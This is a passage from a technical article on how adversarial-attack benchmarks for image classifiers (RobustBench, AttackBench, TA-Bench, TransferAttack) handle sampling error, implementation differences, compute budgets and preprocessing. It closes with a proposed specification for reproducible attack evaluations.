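Li and colleagues report accuracy under attack because they want to add new targets later. They argue that a reasonable success rate often requires every target to classify the original images correctly. If a new network misclassified some of the 5,000 images, they would have to change the set, and earlier results would no longer be comparable. They can report accuracy for any network without changing the images.

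This makes the benchmark easier to extend but doesn't remove a new network's errors on unmodified images. If the network gets 5% of those images wrong and they stay wrong under attack, its accuracy under attack can't exceed 95%, while the original targets could in principle score 100%. Reporting the new network's accuracy on the same 5,000 images before the attack would let readers account for this difference. RobustBench already lists accuracy with and without an attack for each network.

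Another solution is to calculate S separately for each target, on the images that the target classifies correctly. Adding a network then does not change the results for the others. However, a weak network's rate comes from easier images than a strong network's, so this method is better for comparing attacks than for comparing targets.

### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen set is a sample, and another random draw would give a slightly different rate. For a success rate p on n independently drawn images, the 95% margin of error is about

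±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 50%, this gives ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.4 for 5,000. The margin is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. At 90%, for example, it is ±1.9 for 1,000 images. For S, n is the number of images the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network has 76% clean accuracy on 1,000 images, n is 760 and the margin at p = 50% is ±3.6.

Rerunning the attack with different random seeds doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of images. When Croce and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 evaluation with four seeds on the same 5,000 images, the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was 0.010 percentage points. The margin of error from choosing the images is about ±1.2 points, over a hundred times that standard deviation.

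Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, repeated this 10,000 times and found that the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 points. Random sampling can produce conflicting results, as they conclude, but two draws would usually differ by much less than this. The 12.5-point figure compares the two most extreme of 10,000 draws, and sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between those for a transfer rate near 50%.

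### Comparing two attacks on the same images

The margins above apply to a single success rate. If two attacks score 52% and 50% on separate random samples of 1,000 images, the margin on the difference is ±4.4 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the first attack is better. But most papers run both attacks on the same images, and an image that is easy for one attack is often easy for the other. The comparison should then be paired, using only the images where the outcomes differ.

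Let b be the number of images that only the first attack gets past the target, and d the number that only the second does. The difference between the success rates is (b − d)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference between the attacks' success rates. The table shows two ways attacks on 1,000 images could score 52% and 50%.

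| Both succeed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 30 | 10 | 470 | 2.0 ± 1.2 points |
| 350 | 170 | 150 | 330 | 2.0 ± 3.5 points |

In the first case the lead is convincing. If each of the 40 disagreements were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. In the second case a difference this large could easily be chance. Both rows have the same pair of success rates, so readers can't tell which case applies unless the paper reports the outcome for each image, or at least b and d.

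Many reported gains are large enough that this hardly matters. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* reports transfer gains of 10 to 35 points over earlier methods, and *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* reports gains of 5 to 30 points. Xie and colleagues beat the competition's winning attack by 6.6 points, which would exceed the unpaired margin even on 1,000 images.

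Neighbouring methods differ by much less. In Wang and colleagues' table, the attacks IE-FGSM and GNP average 43.1% and 43.6%, a difference of about five images per network. Li and colleagues' three best combinations of techniques leave average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%, so the first and third differ by two images for a typical surrogate and target. Li and colleagues name the first as the best combination but call the gap marginal.

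On one frequently attacked CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, the best attack leads the second by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images. Sampling error does not matter if the aim is to find that network's worst case on those images, because three more adversarial examples lower the known upper bound on its robust accuracy. But a lead of three images is almost no evidence of which attack would do better on other images or another network.

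## How attack code and computing budgets change the results

Two teams can attack the same checkpoint with the same images and the same ε and still disagree about how strong an attack is. Their implementations of the attack may differ, and one team may run its version for much longer.

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure both effects. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, counting each norm separately, from six public libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and from the inventors' own code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks, including an undefended ResNet-50. They report a total of 815 experiments, but these numbers add up to 650. With few exceptions, they used each program's default settings.

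### Why equal iterations are not equal budgets

Papers often give every attack the same number of iterations, but an iteration takes more computation in some attacks than in others. The iterated gradient-sign attack needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack need two backward passes because they calculate the gradients of two label scores separately. Other attacks restart from several random points, or repeat the whole run to tune an internal setting.

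AttackBench instead allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is 1,000 iterations for the simplest attacks. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once the attack has used them up, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress.

AttackBench compares the smallest perturbations that attacks can find, so it ran each fixed-budget attack at ten values of ε. It doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success until the smallest successful ε lay between two tested values, then narrowed that range. This left each run with only about 100 iterations.

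### The best image and the last one

Many attack programs return the last image they computed, which may not be the best one. Suppose the last four steps of a minimum-norm attack produce images at distances of 0.50, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.45 from the original, and the network mislabels only those at 0.50 and 0.48. The attack has found an adversarial example at 0.48, but the program returns the image at 0.45, which the network labels correctly, so the researcher records a failure.

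AttackBench's wrapper saves the best image found at any step. This is fairer to the attack as a method, but it hides a fault in the program, so someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get weaker results than AttackBench reports.

In a transfer attack, the attacker can't pick the best image this way, because they don't see the target's output. They could pick the image that works best on the surrogate, but that image may not work best on the target.

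### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench records the size of the smallest perturbation with which the attack fooled the network. It uses these sizes to plot the network's accuracy against the perturbation limit ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack makes it fall at smaller values of ε, which reduces the area under it.

The score compares this area with that of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Let ρ be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area for the best attack, then

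optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best attack on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under a curve equals the average perturbation, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so A* is 2.5. An attack that needs perturbations of 1, 3, 4 and 5 has an area of 3 and scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%.

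The score puts fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one scale and doesn't depend on a single choice of ε. But the hardest image strongly affects it. If the fourth image needed a perturbation of 40 and the attack found one of 41, the score would be 98%, even with the other three results unchanged. A gap of a point or two between leading attacks is therefore hard to interpret.

### The leading attacks

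The table gives the highest score for each norm, averaged over the networks. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGDt, 99.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and APGDt is a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn. The other three are minimum-norm attacks, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

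Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the top attacks had similar scores. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, published in 2016, scored 98.0%, 1.2 points below the best attack. The gap was larger under ℓ0, where σ-zero led the next attack by more than 12 points on both datasets.

The averages also hide some failures on individual networks. The original code for FAB, another minimum-norm attack, scored 96.8% under ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network but 1.4% on a network whose defence obscures its gradients.

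### One attack, several versions

The choice of code often mattered more than the choice of attack. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Attack and norm | Networks | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| Basic iterative method, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% |
| FMN, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |

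ART's version of APGD starts from five random points at each ε, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small values of ε. They might do no harm with a larger allowance, so AttackBench's rankings reflect a program's default settings as much as its code.

The last row shows that the inventors' code isn't always the best version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two programs maximise different losses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they score about the same on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results for ℓ2 are also inconsistent. In the text, the original code is 59.7 points behind AdvLib, but in the results table the two are similar.

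Foolbox's version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, performed far worse than the other two versions under ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it matched them to the first decimal place on three CIFAR-10 networks. Checking a library's attack under one norm therefore doesn't validate it under another.

If perturbation size is unlimited, a weak implementation of an attack can still have a high success rate. ART's version of the basic iterative method fooled one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 93.2% of images, and Foolbox's version fooled it on all of them. But ART's version had an optimality score of only 0.7%, compared with 95.0% for Foolbox's, because ART's perturbations were far larger than necessary.

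Under ℓ2 on the CIFAR-10 networks, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never attacked anything. It still scored between 56% and 71%, which is puzzling because the formula gives zero for an attack that changes nothing.

The team also lists five programming errors:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an already misclassified image, crashes if the network labels any starting image correctly.
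- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because the code covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
- ART's JSMA has no untargeted version.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes under ℓ0.

Cinà and colleagues also count five errors in their conference paper but describe only three, omitting those in FAB and JSMA. Researchers will notice a crash, but the programs with low scores in the table finished running and returned images that looked like normal results.

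A follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), describes three recurring faults: mismatched targets and measures of success, library versions that nobody checked against the original code, and unequal computation. The team warns that a network can appear robust only because the test used a weak attack. A weak version of an old attack also makes a new attack look better than it is.

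### Two settings for transfer attacks

The two large transfer benchmarks, by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, use very different settings for their main untargeted ℓ∞ tests.

| | Li and colleagues (2023) | Wang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 | 10 |
| Step size | 1/255 | 1.6/255 |
| Steps needed to use the whole budget | 8 | 10 |
| Surrogate | Ten networks in turn | Usually ResNet-50 |
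| Altered copies of the image per step | One | Depends on the attack |

With Wang and colleagues' settings, a pixel value can change by the full budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. This favours attacks that keep a steady direction, for example by using momentum or averaging several gradients. With Li and colleagues' settings, a pixel value can reach the limit in eight steps, leaving 92 in which it can change direction. That probably favours attacks that alter the image at random before each gradient calculation, since even one altered copy per step provides gradients from 100 different versions of the image. Running the same attacks under both settings would test these predictions.

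The two teams also add new techniques to different attacks. Wang and colleagues usually start with MI-FGSM, the iterated gradient-sign attack with momentum. In their tests, averaging gradients over copies of the image at several brightness scales raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 47.9%. Admix, which also mixes in a little of another image, raised it to 56.6%. When Li and colleagues added each technique to their strongest combination of other methods, the attack became weaker, and the targets' average accuracy rose from 42.42% to 43.12% with scaling and to 44.11% with Admix.

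Differences in computation may explain part of this disagreement. Both techniques originally averaged the gradients of several copies at each step, but Li and colleagues allowed only one copy in order to limit computation. They note that any method that alters the image could benefit from more copies.

The same attack name can refer to different methods or implementations. "PI-FGSM" is a patch-wise attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and a momentum method in Li and colleagues'. For the translation-invariant attack, Li and colleagues shift the image itself, which they found more effective than the usual shortcut of smoothing the gradient. Wang and colleagues describe the shortcut, which in their results helps against some defences but lowers the success rate against the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%.

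### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks did worse than older ones when all were run against the same networks with the same ε and number of steps. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using others from nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that follow it in a roughly chronological list, 10 scored lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Among attacks that transform the image, 7 of the 15 listed after DEM scored below its 68.1%.

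They blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out strong baselines. For instance, several papers on image transformations compared their attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

Wang and colleagues give each attack the same number of steps, but not the same amount of computation. VMI-FGSM calculates several gradients per step and AI-FGTM only one, so VMI-FGSM's higher success rate doesn't show that AI-FGTM uses computation inefficiently. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because it also calculates one gradient per step, and its success rate is still two points higher than AI-FGTM's. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the computation used, but their own tables give only success rates.

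### What a large ε rewards

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an untargeted attack at the larger budget, 16/255, may succeed simply by damaging the image, without exploiting any weakness that the surrogate and target share. They prefer 4/255 for untargeted attacks, but also accept targeted attacks at 16/255, because damage alone is unlikely to produce one particular label. They advise against using targeted attacks at 4/255 as a main test, since most of them almost never succeed.

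The 2026 transfer benchmark shows that an attack's goal can matter a lot. Three image-transforming attacks, BSR, DeCoWA and L2T, average 74.0%, 74.4% and 76.4% in the untargeted tests. In the targeted tests, which use the same ε but 300 steps, they average 23.6%, 23.8% and 56.6%, so L2T's lead over DeCoWA grows from 2.0 to 32.8 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the untargeted successes came from image damage, because the number of steps changed too. Adding random noise of the same size to the test images would help to show how much damage alone can do.

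### Random seeds and hardware

Many attacks start from a random point or alter the image at random, so their results vary from run to run. The results of the RobustBench evaluation varied by only about a hundredth of a percentage point across four seeds, but the evaluation combined several attacks, which probably reduced the effect of chance in any one of them. Li and colleagues found that starting from a random point instead of the original image made little difference and was usually slightly worse.

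Runs can differ even with a fixed seed, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A gradient-sign attack can magnify this tiny difference. If a gradient entry is close to zero, rounding can flip its sign, and the pixel value then moves a full step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 1/255, the two runs differ by 2/255 at that value, and later steps can increase the difference.

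Two runs can therefore produce different images and still have almost the same success rate. The three versions of FMN that agreed to the first decimal place suggest that such differences had little effect on AttackBench's averages, at least for that attack. Similar evidence seems to be missing for transfer attacks. It would be most useful for those that take only ten steps and change the image at random in each step, because unlucky changes have the fewest chances to average out.

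## What a reproducible attack benchmark should require

Whether a second run of an attack confirms the first depends on what the second team wanted to find out. People use "reproducibility" for at least three aims:

- Repeating a result means running the same files again and getting the same number.
- Reproducing it means writing new code from the published description and getting about the same number.
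- Generalising it means reaching the same conclusion with other models.

Repeating a result requires the original weights, code and images. Reproducing it requires a written record of every setting, including library defaults. Generalising it requires the outcome for each image, so that researchers can compare attacks on individual images, and attack code that accepts new models.

A reproducible result can still mislead. RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network. For one CIFAR-10 defence, whose inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, AutoAttack gave 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Other teams could have reproduced the 18.50% exactly without noticing the problem. Square Attack's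 original result was the clue, because it had lowered accuracy more than 10 points below the level the gradient attacks reached, despite using less information about the network. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this gap exceeds 0.2 points.

### What four benchmarks fix

RobustBench, AttackBench and two transfer benchmarks, TA-Bench (Li and colleagues) and TransferAttack (Wang and colleagues), all provide public code and common test conditions. They differ in which settings they fix, which they document and which they leave open.

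| | RobustBench | TA-Bench | TransferAttack | AttackBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model ID, with a Google Drive address | timm model names | Model names | RobustBench model IDs |
| Preprocessing | Submitter's choice, absent from the result record | Each target's official steps | Resizing to 224 × 224, details left to the code | Left to the code |
| ImageNet test images | 5,000 published IDs | 5,000, with a promise of filenames | 1,000 public images | 5,000, with a hash for each |
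| Budget | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 5 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | None, seeks the smallest perturbation |
| Main result | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack | Misclassification among all images | Optimality score |
| Adversarial images | Absent from the record | No announced release | Code writes them to a folder | Distances only |
| Software versions | Mostly minimum versions | Left to the code | Minimum versions | Minimum versions |
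| Computation | AutoAttack's standard settings | 100 steps | 10 or 300 steps | At most 2,000 passes, counted |

RobustBench comes closest to fixing the weights and images, but its result file has no field for preprocessing. The file contains only the paper's details, the architecture, ε and the accuracies. Croce and colleagues do ask everyone who submits an ImageNet network to specify its preprocessing, either by picking a ready-made option or by supplying any torchvision-compatible transform.

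Incomplete records make small discrepancies hard to explain. RobustBench gives its standard ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 76.52% in the ℓ∞ table and 76.72% in the table for image corruptions, a difference of ten images if both figures come from the same 5,000 images. Package versions may explain the difference, since the documentation warns that even clean accuracy can fluctuate with them, but the records don't include the versions.

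A Google Drive address gives a checkpoint's location but doesn't identify its contents, and it can stop working. Croce and colleagues advise users to install the latest code because automatic downloads may fail in the stable release. A team that uses the stable release to keep its software fixed may therefore be unable to download the models.

Whether a team gets a fixed version of AutoAttack can depend on how it installs RobustBench. The software index Ecosyste.ms shows two lists of requirements for RobustBench, one that specifies a particular commit of AutoAttack and one that accepts any version.

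AttackBench identifies each image by a SHA-512 hash. Cinà and colleagues give two reasons: other teams can't reconstruct an arbitrary subset without a list, and a dataset's contents can change over time. The program hashes each sample just before the attack receives it, so even the slightest difference in preprocessing should change the hash. The hash is therefore a strict test of whether two teams attacked the same pixels, but it doesn't show how much the pixels differ. Anyone who has only the hashes must preprocess and hash the validation images to find the right ones.

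For each image, AttackBench records the hash, the number of passes, the running time and two distances, one for the image the attack returned and one for the best image it found. Researchers with a new attack can submit a file of these results, and the benchmark updates its ranking without rerunning the other attacks, which saves a lot of computation. However, checking a submitted distance requires the adversarial image or a new run of the attack.

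The newer code in *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, requires every attack to accept and return images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its software requirements are looser. It needs PyTorch 2.4 or later and torchvision 0.19 or later, and users have to install one of the attack libraries from whatever code is on GitHub at the time. RobustBench, by contrast, now requires exactly version 1.0.9 of timm. Requiring an exact version makes results easier to repeat, but that version eventually becomes outdated.

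### What conferences ask for

General conference rules don't fill these gaps. On the 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors state whether they disclose everything another team needs to reproduce the main results, whether the code and data are open, and what computing resources they used. They may answer no and explain why. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark.

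Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share their code, data and other research materials by default or justify withholding them. It also awards separate badges for materials that are available, materials that work and materials that yield the paper's main results. Evaluators normally award the last badge after running the authors' own files, so it is mostly evidence that the result can be repeated with those files. A paper could earn it even if its written description is too vague for anyone to reproduce the attack from scratch.

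### A specification

An attack benchmark should therefore set its own requirements. The following eight cover the differences that have changed published results.

1. Identify the weights by the full hash of the file, and name the library and version that build the network. The name "ResNet-50" covers two torchvision checkpoints, and either file also loads into a network with a different stride. A transfer attack needs the same details for the surrogate.

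2. List every preprocessing step in order, from the image file to the network's input. Each step needs its library, version and settings, including the decoder, the interpolation rule, antialiasing, the sizes, the crop and any rounding. "Bilinear" alone is not enough, since Pillow's version and OpenCV's differ. The list should also show whether the attacker adds the perturbation before or after these steps.

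3. Publish the image filenames, the rule for choosing them and a hash of each prepared image. The filenames let a team reproduce the set with its own code, and the hashes tell it whether its pixels match. If the rule excludes images that some network misclassifies, the benchmark should name that network and the preprocessing used in the selection.

4. State the norm, the pixel scale and the point of measurement together, for example "ℓ∞, 8 of 255 steps, on the 224 × 224 image before normalisation". Then measure the saved images and report the largest change. AutoAttack already does something similar. At the end of a run it prints the largest perturbation, the lowest and highest pixel values and the number of invalid entries, which would catch many scale and clipping errors.

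5. Give the formula for success and the four counts behind it: images right before and after the attack, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. Readers can calculate all the common measures from these counts. The predicted labels for each image should go in a separate file, since the counts don't allow a paired comparison of two attacks.

6. Publish the attack code at a fixed commit, with every setting, default values included, and the random seeds. Default values matter, as ART's extra random starts for APGD showed. The hardware and software versions belong here too. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, list their graphics card and the exact versions of PyTorch, CUDA, timm and torchvision. They also removed a padding operation from their image generator because it gave slightly different results from run to run. This helps others repeat their numbers, although their generator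 now differs slightly from the one in earlier papers.

7. Count the forward and backward passes per image on each network, and the queries to the target. Counts are comparable between laboratories, whereas running times are comparable only on the same hardware.

8. Release the adversarial images in a lossless format.

Of these requirements, releasing the adversarial images helps most with reproducing a result. Attack code becomes harder to run every year, but a PNG file from 2026 will probably still open in 2036, so another team could check the score without installing the attack. TransferAttack's code already suits this, because it creates the adversarial images with one command and scores the saved folder with another.

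### A complete record

The example below describes a transfer attack from one torchvision ResNet-50 to another. A paper could summarise it as "we attack a pretrained ResNet-50 using a ResNet-50 surrogate", but that would omit almost all of the details. The settings would work together, but the software versions are only examples and the results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | torchvision `resnet50`, weights `IMAGENET1K_V2`, file resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth, with all 64 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
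| Surrogate | torchvision `resnet50`, weights `IMAGENET1K_V1`, file resnet50-0676ba61.pth, with its full hash |
| Software | Python 3.11.9, PyTorch 2.4.0, torchvision 0.19.0, Pillow 10.4.0, CUDA 12.1 |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA V100, 32-bit arithmetic, batches of 50 images |
| Test images | RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet validation images, including those the target misclassifies; list of filenames and hashes attached |
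| Decoding | Pillow, to RGB with 8 bits per value |
| Rescaling | Short side to 232 pixels; Pillow bilinear with antialiasing; result in 8 bits |
| Cropping | Central 224 × 224 pixels, with torchvision's `CenterCrop` |
| Position of the perturbation | After cropping and before normalisation, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Normalisation, both networks | Means 0.485, 0.456, 0.406; standard deviations 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
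| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255, measured on the saved image |
| Attack | Untargeted iterated gradient-sign attack on the cross-entropy loss; 10 steps of 1/255 from the clean image; code commit attached |
| Randomness | No random draws; PyTorch's deterministic mode on |
| Computation per image | Surrogate: 10 forward and 10 backward passes. Target: no queries during the attack, 2 forward passes for scoring |
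| Saving | Nearest whole step, 8-bit PNG, reloaded before scoring |
| Preprocessing of the saved image | Normalisation only |
| Largest saved change | 8 steps |
| Right before, right after | 3,434 images |
| Right before, wrong after | 606 images |
| Wrong before, right after | 20 images |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 940 images |
| Success | 606 of the 4,040 images first classified correctly, or 15.0% |
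| Attached files | Adversarial images, predicted labels and scores, reference image with its input values; a hash for each file |

Readers can use the four counts to convert the result to metrics that other benchmarks use. The target misclassifies 1,546 of the 5,000 adversarial images, so the error rate over all images is 30.9%, about twice the success rate in the record, and accuracy under attack is 69.1%.

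The record also shows that this experiment tests only the network, because the saved image goes to the target without further resizing or cropping. A claim about deployed systems would need a second score measured with the target's full preprocessing.

### An acceptance test

Before comparing a new attack with published results, a team should check that its copy of the benchmark works. Three tests are enough to find most faults.

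The first requirement is to reproduce the published clean accuracy. With torchvision's V2 weights and PyTorch's preprocessing, ResNet-50 should label about 40,429 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. RobustBench's developers have automated a similar test, which compares each model's accuracy on 10,000 images with the stored record. A quicker version checks only that accuracy on 200 images exceeds a threshold such as 70%. Both of torchvision's ResNet-50 checkpoints would normally pass the quicker test, so a pass doesn't show which one was used.

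Even the full test misses some mistakes. Rescaling to 256 pixels instead of 232 lowers the V2 network's accuracy only slightly more than legitimate differences between software versions can, so any tolerance wide enough to allow those differences would come close to allowing the wrong size too. Replacing Pillow's bilinear filter with its bicubic one would almost certainly pass.

The second test catches these mistakes by comparing the network's input for one reference photograph, value by value. The benchmark should publish all 150,528 numbers and not just their hash, because the pattern of differences helps to locate the fault:

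- Scattered differences of one step suggest another JPEG decoder.
- Differences along edges and in fine texture suggest another interpolation rule or antialiasing setting.
- Numbers that match after a shift of one column suggest a different crop. When the number of spare columns is odd, one side must lose an extra column, and the library's rounding rule decides which.
- Numbers that differ by a constant factor or offset suggest the wrong normalisation.

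The photograph should be much larger than the network's input, because a small one would barely reveal a missing antialiasing step. It should also have fine texture and an odd number of spare columns after rescaling. The benchmark's maintainers could take the picture themselves to avoid any question about the right to share it.

If the input matches but clean accuracy doesn't, the error is probably in the weights, the architecture or the labels. For example, a ResNet-50 with its stride in the wrong place misclassifies some images even when its input is correct.

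The third test is to run the network again on the saved adversarial images. The predicted labels should match the published ones except where the network's two highest scores are nearly equal, since tiny rounding differences between graphics processors can then change the label. Publishing the scores lets another team check that all its mismatches come from these near-ties. Minimum-norm attacks will produce more such mismatches, but a benchmark could reduce them by requiring these attacks to leave a small gap between the two scores.

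These tests check the scoring but not the attack code, so a team that plans to modify the attack should also rerun it on a few hundred images. The resulting pixels need not be identical to the published ones, but the success rate should be close to the published rate on the same images.

### A sensitivity test

An attack can pass every acceptance test and still rank first only because of the choice of checkpoint or resizing code. A benchmark can check for this by adding a second plausible preprocessing pipeline and a second checkpoint of the same architecture, then repeating the ranking on all four combinations. For the ResNet-50 in the example, the second pipeline could apply the target's own resizing and cropping to the saved images, and the second checkpoint could come from timm.

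Testing all four combinations takes little compute for transfer attacks, because the same saved images can be reused. Scoring ten attacks on 5,000 images in all four takes 200,000 forward passes, about a sixth of one pass over ImageNet's training images. A white-box or query attack has to run again for each combination.

The benchmark's designers should choose the alternatives before anyone sees the results, so that authors can't pick the ones that suit them. A strict but reasonable rule would rank one attack above another only if it leads in all four combinations and the paired margin of error excludes a tie in the main one. Otherwise the benchmark should publish the four results without ranking the two attacks.

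Two evaluations of TransferAttack show how much attack rankings can change. The evaluation in the documentation of *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a ResNet-18 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per category. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate and the 1,000 competition images. Both evaluations include four transformers as targets (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), and the table gives each attack's average success rate over those four.

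| Attack | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| RAP | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| IE-FGSM | 33.7% | 30.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| SMI-FGRM | 27.4% | 41.9% |

SMI-FGRM rose from last of these six attacks, 1.9 points behind MI-FGSM, to third, 19.1 points ahead of MI-FGSM. MIG fell from first to fourth, although its rate hardly changed. The new surrogate is a likely cause, but the images also changed, and the attack code or settings may have changed too. A benchmark that varied one choice at a time could separate these explanations.

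The 2024 documentation also lists DenseNet-121 as a target model in its text but reports results for "DenseNet-101". This is probably a typing error, and a hash beside the name would have confirmed which model was used.

Four combinations can expose a fragile ranking, but a ranking that holds across all four may still fail elsewhere. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) used 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test transfer attacks that combine several surrogates. Some of these attacks also query the target to refine the perturbation. Existing methods did not carry over to the harder settings, and querying the target helped little or not at all, contrary to earlier claims. A paper that makes a general claim about transfer needs to test different architectures and defended targets as well as a second ResNet-50.

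### The burden on small groups

These requirements add work for authors, especially in groups with only one graphics card, but the extra computation is modest. Checking clean accuracy takes 50,000 forward passes, and scoring the 5,000 saved images takes one pass each. Together, these checks need a small fraction of the computation for a 100-step attack on the same 5,000 images.

Storage is a bigger problem for large comparisons than for single papers. An uncompressed image of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so a set of 5,000 takes 753 megabytes. Storing one set for each of AttackBench's 140 ImageNet experiments would take about 105 gigabytes. A benchmark of that size could keep every image for the leading attacks and a fixed sample of 500 for each of the others.

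Writing the record by hand would be tedious and error-prone. A program can collect the versions, compute the hashes, measure the perturbations and count the passes, as AttackBench's wrapper already does. Maintainers would write the program once, and everyone could use it.

Benchmarks can also accept incomplete entries if they label them. Croce and colleagues allow authors to add a network to RobustBench temporarily without its checkpoint. They mark the result as unverified and may remove it if the checkpoint never arrives. An attack benchmark could do the same for results without saved images. This seems better than excluding a small group or presenting all entries as equally well supported.

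### Old targets and tuned attacks

Using a fixed set of target networks makes results comparable, but researchers may end up attacking networks that are no longer used. Croce and colleagues raise a similar objection to the 2017 and 2018 competitions, which had deadlines and so captured only the best defences of their time. They designed RobustBench to stay open to new entries.

An open benchmark has the opposite problem, because its name can refer to different tests in different years, as TransferAttack's did. Numbered editions would solve both problems. Each edition would keep its targets, images and software permanently, the next could replace any of them, and papers would cite the edition they used. For transfer attacks, the maintainers could score the old adversarial images on each new target with 5,000 forward passes per attack, so earlier attacks would stay in the ranking without anyone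 having to run their code again.

Researchers may also tune their attacks to a fixed list of models. Croce and colleagues saw this risk on CIFAR-10, where many papers tested new attacks on the same two defended networks. Averaging over more networks reduces this risk, though researchers can still tune to a long public list. Cinà and colleagues give the same reason for scoring attacks on several models.

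Keeping a few targets secret until an edition closes would protect better, but it conflicts with openness, since nobody can repeat a result on a network they don't have. The maintainers could limit the conflict by publishing hashes of the secret checkpoints at the start and the checkpoints at the end. Anyone could then verify that the maintainers had not swapped the targets after seeing the attacks.

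### Licences and private targets

ImageNet's licensing makes it awkward to publish the test images, altered or not. RobustBench downloads the CIFAR sets automatically, but users must obtain ImageNet themselves, which requires an academic email address. Cinà and colleagues published hashes instead of images because sharing the images risked infringing licences. The 2024 version of TransferAttack, however, offered its 1,000 validation images for download.

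A benchmark can avoid sharing the photographs by publishing only the perturbations. Another team would obtain ImageNet, prepare each photograph, check its hash and add the perturbation. If the budget lets each value change by at most 8 steps, there are 17 possible changes, from −8 to 8, so the perturbations take about half the space of uncompressed images. Faint outlines of a photograph may still show in its perturbation, and a lawyer would have to judge whether that matters legally.

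This method works only if the other team's prepared pixels match exactly. If its decoder gives slightly different values, adding the perturbation produces an image that the original team never tested. Most fixed-budget attacks would probably still succeed, but many minimum-norm attacks would not. For those, a benchmark would do better to use photographs that it is allowed to redistribute.

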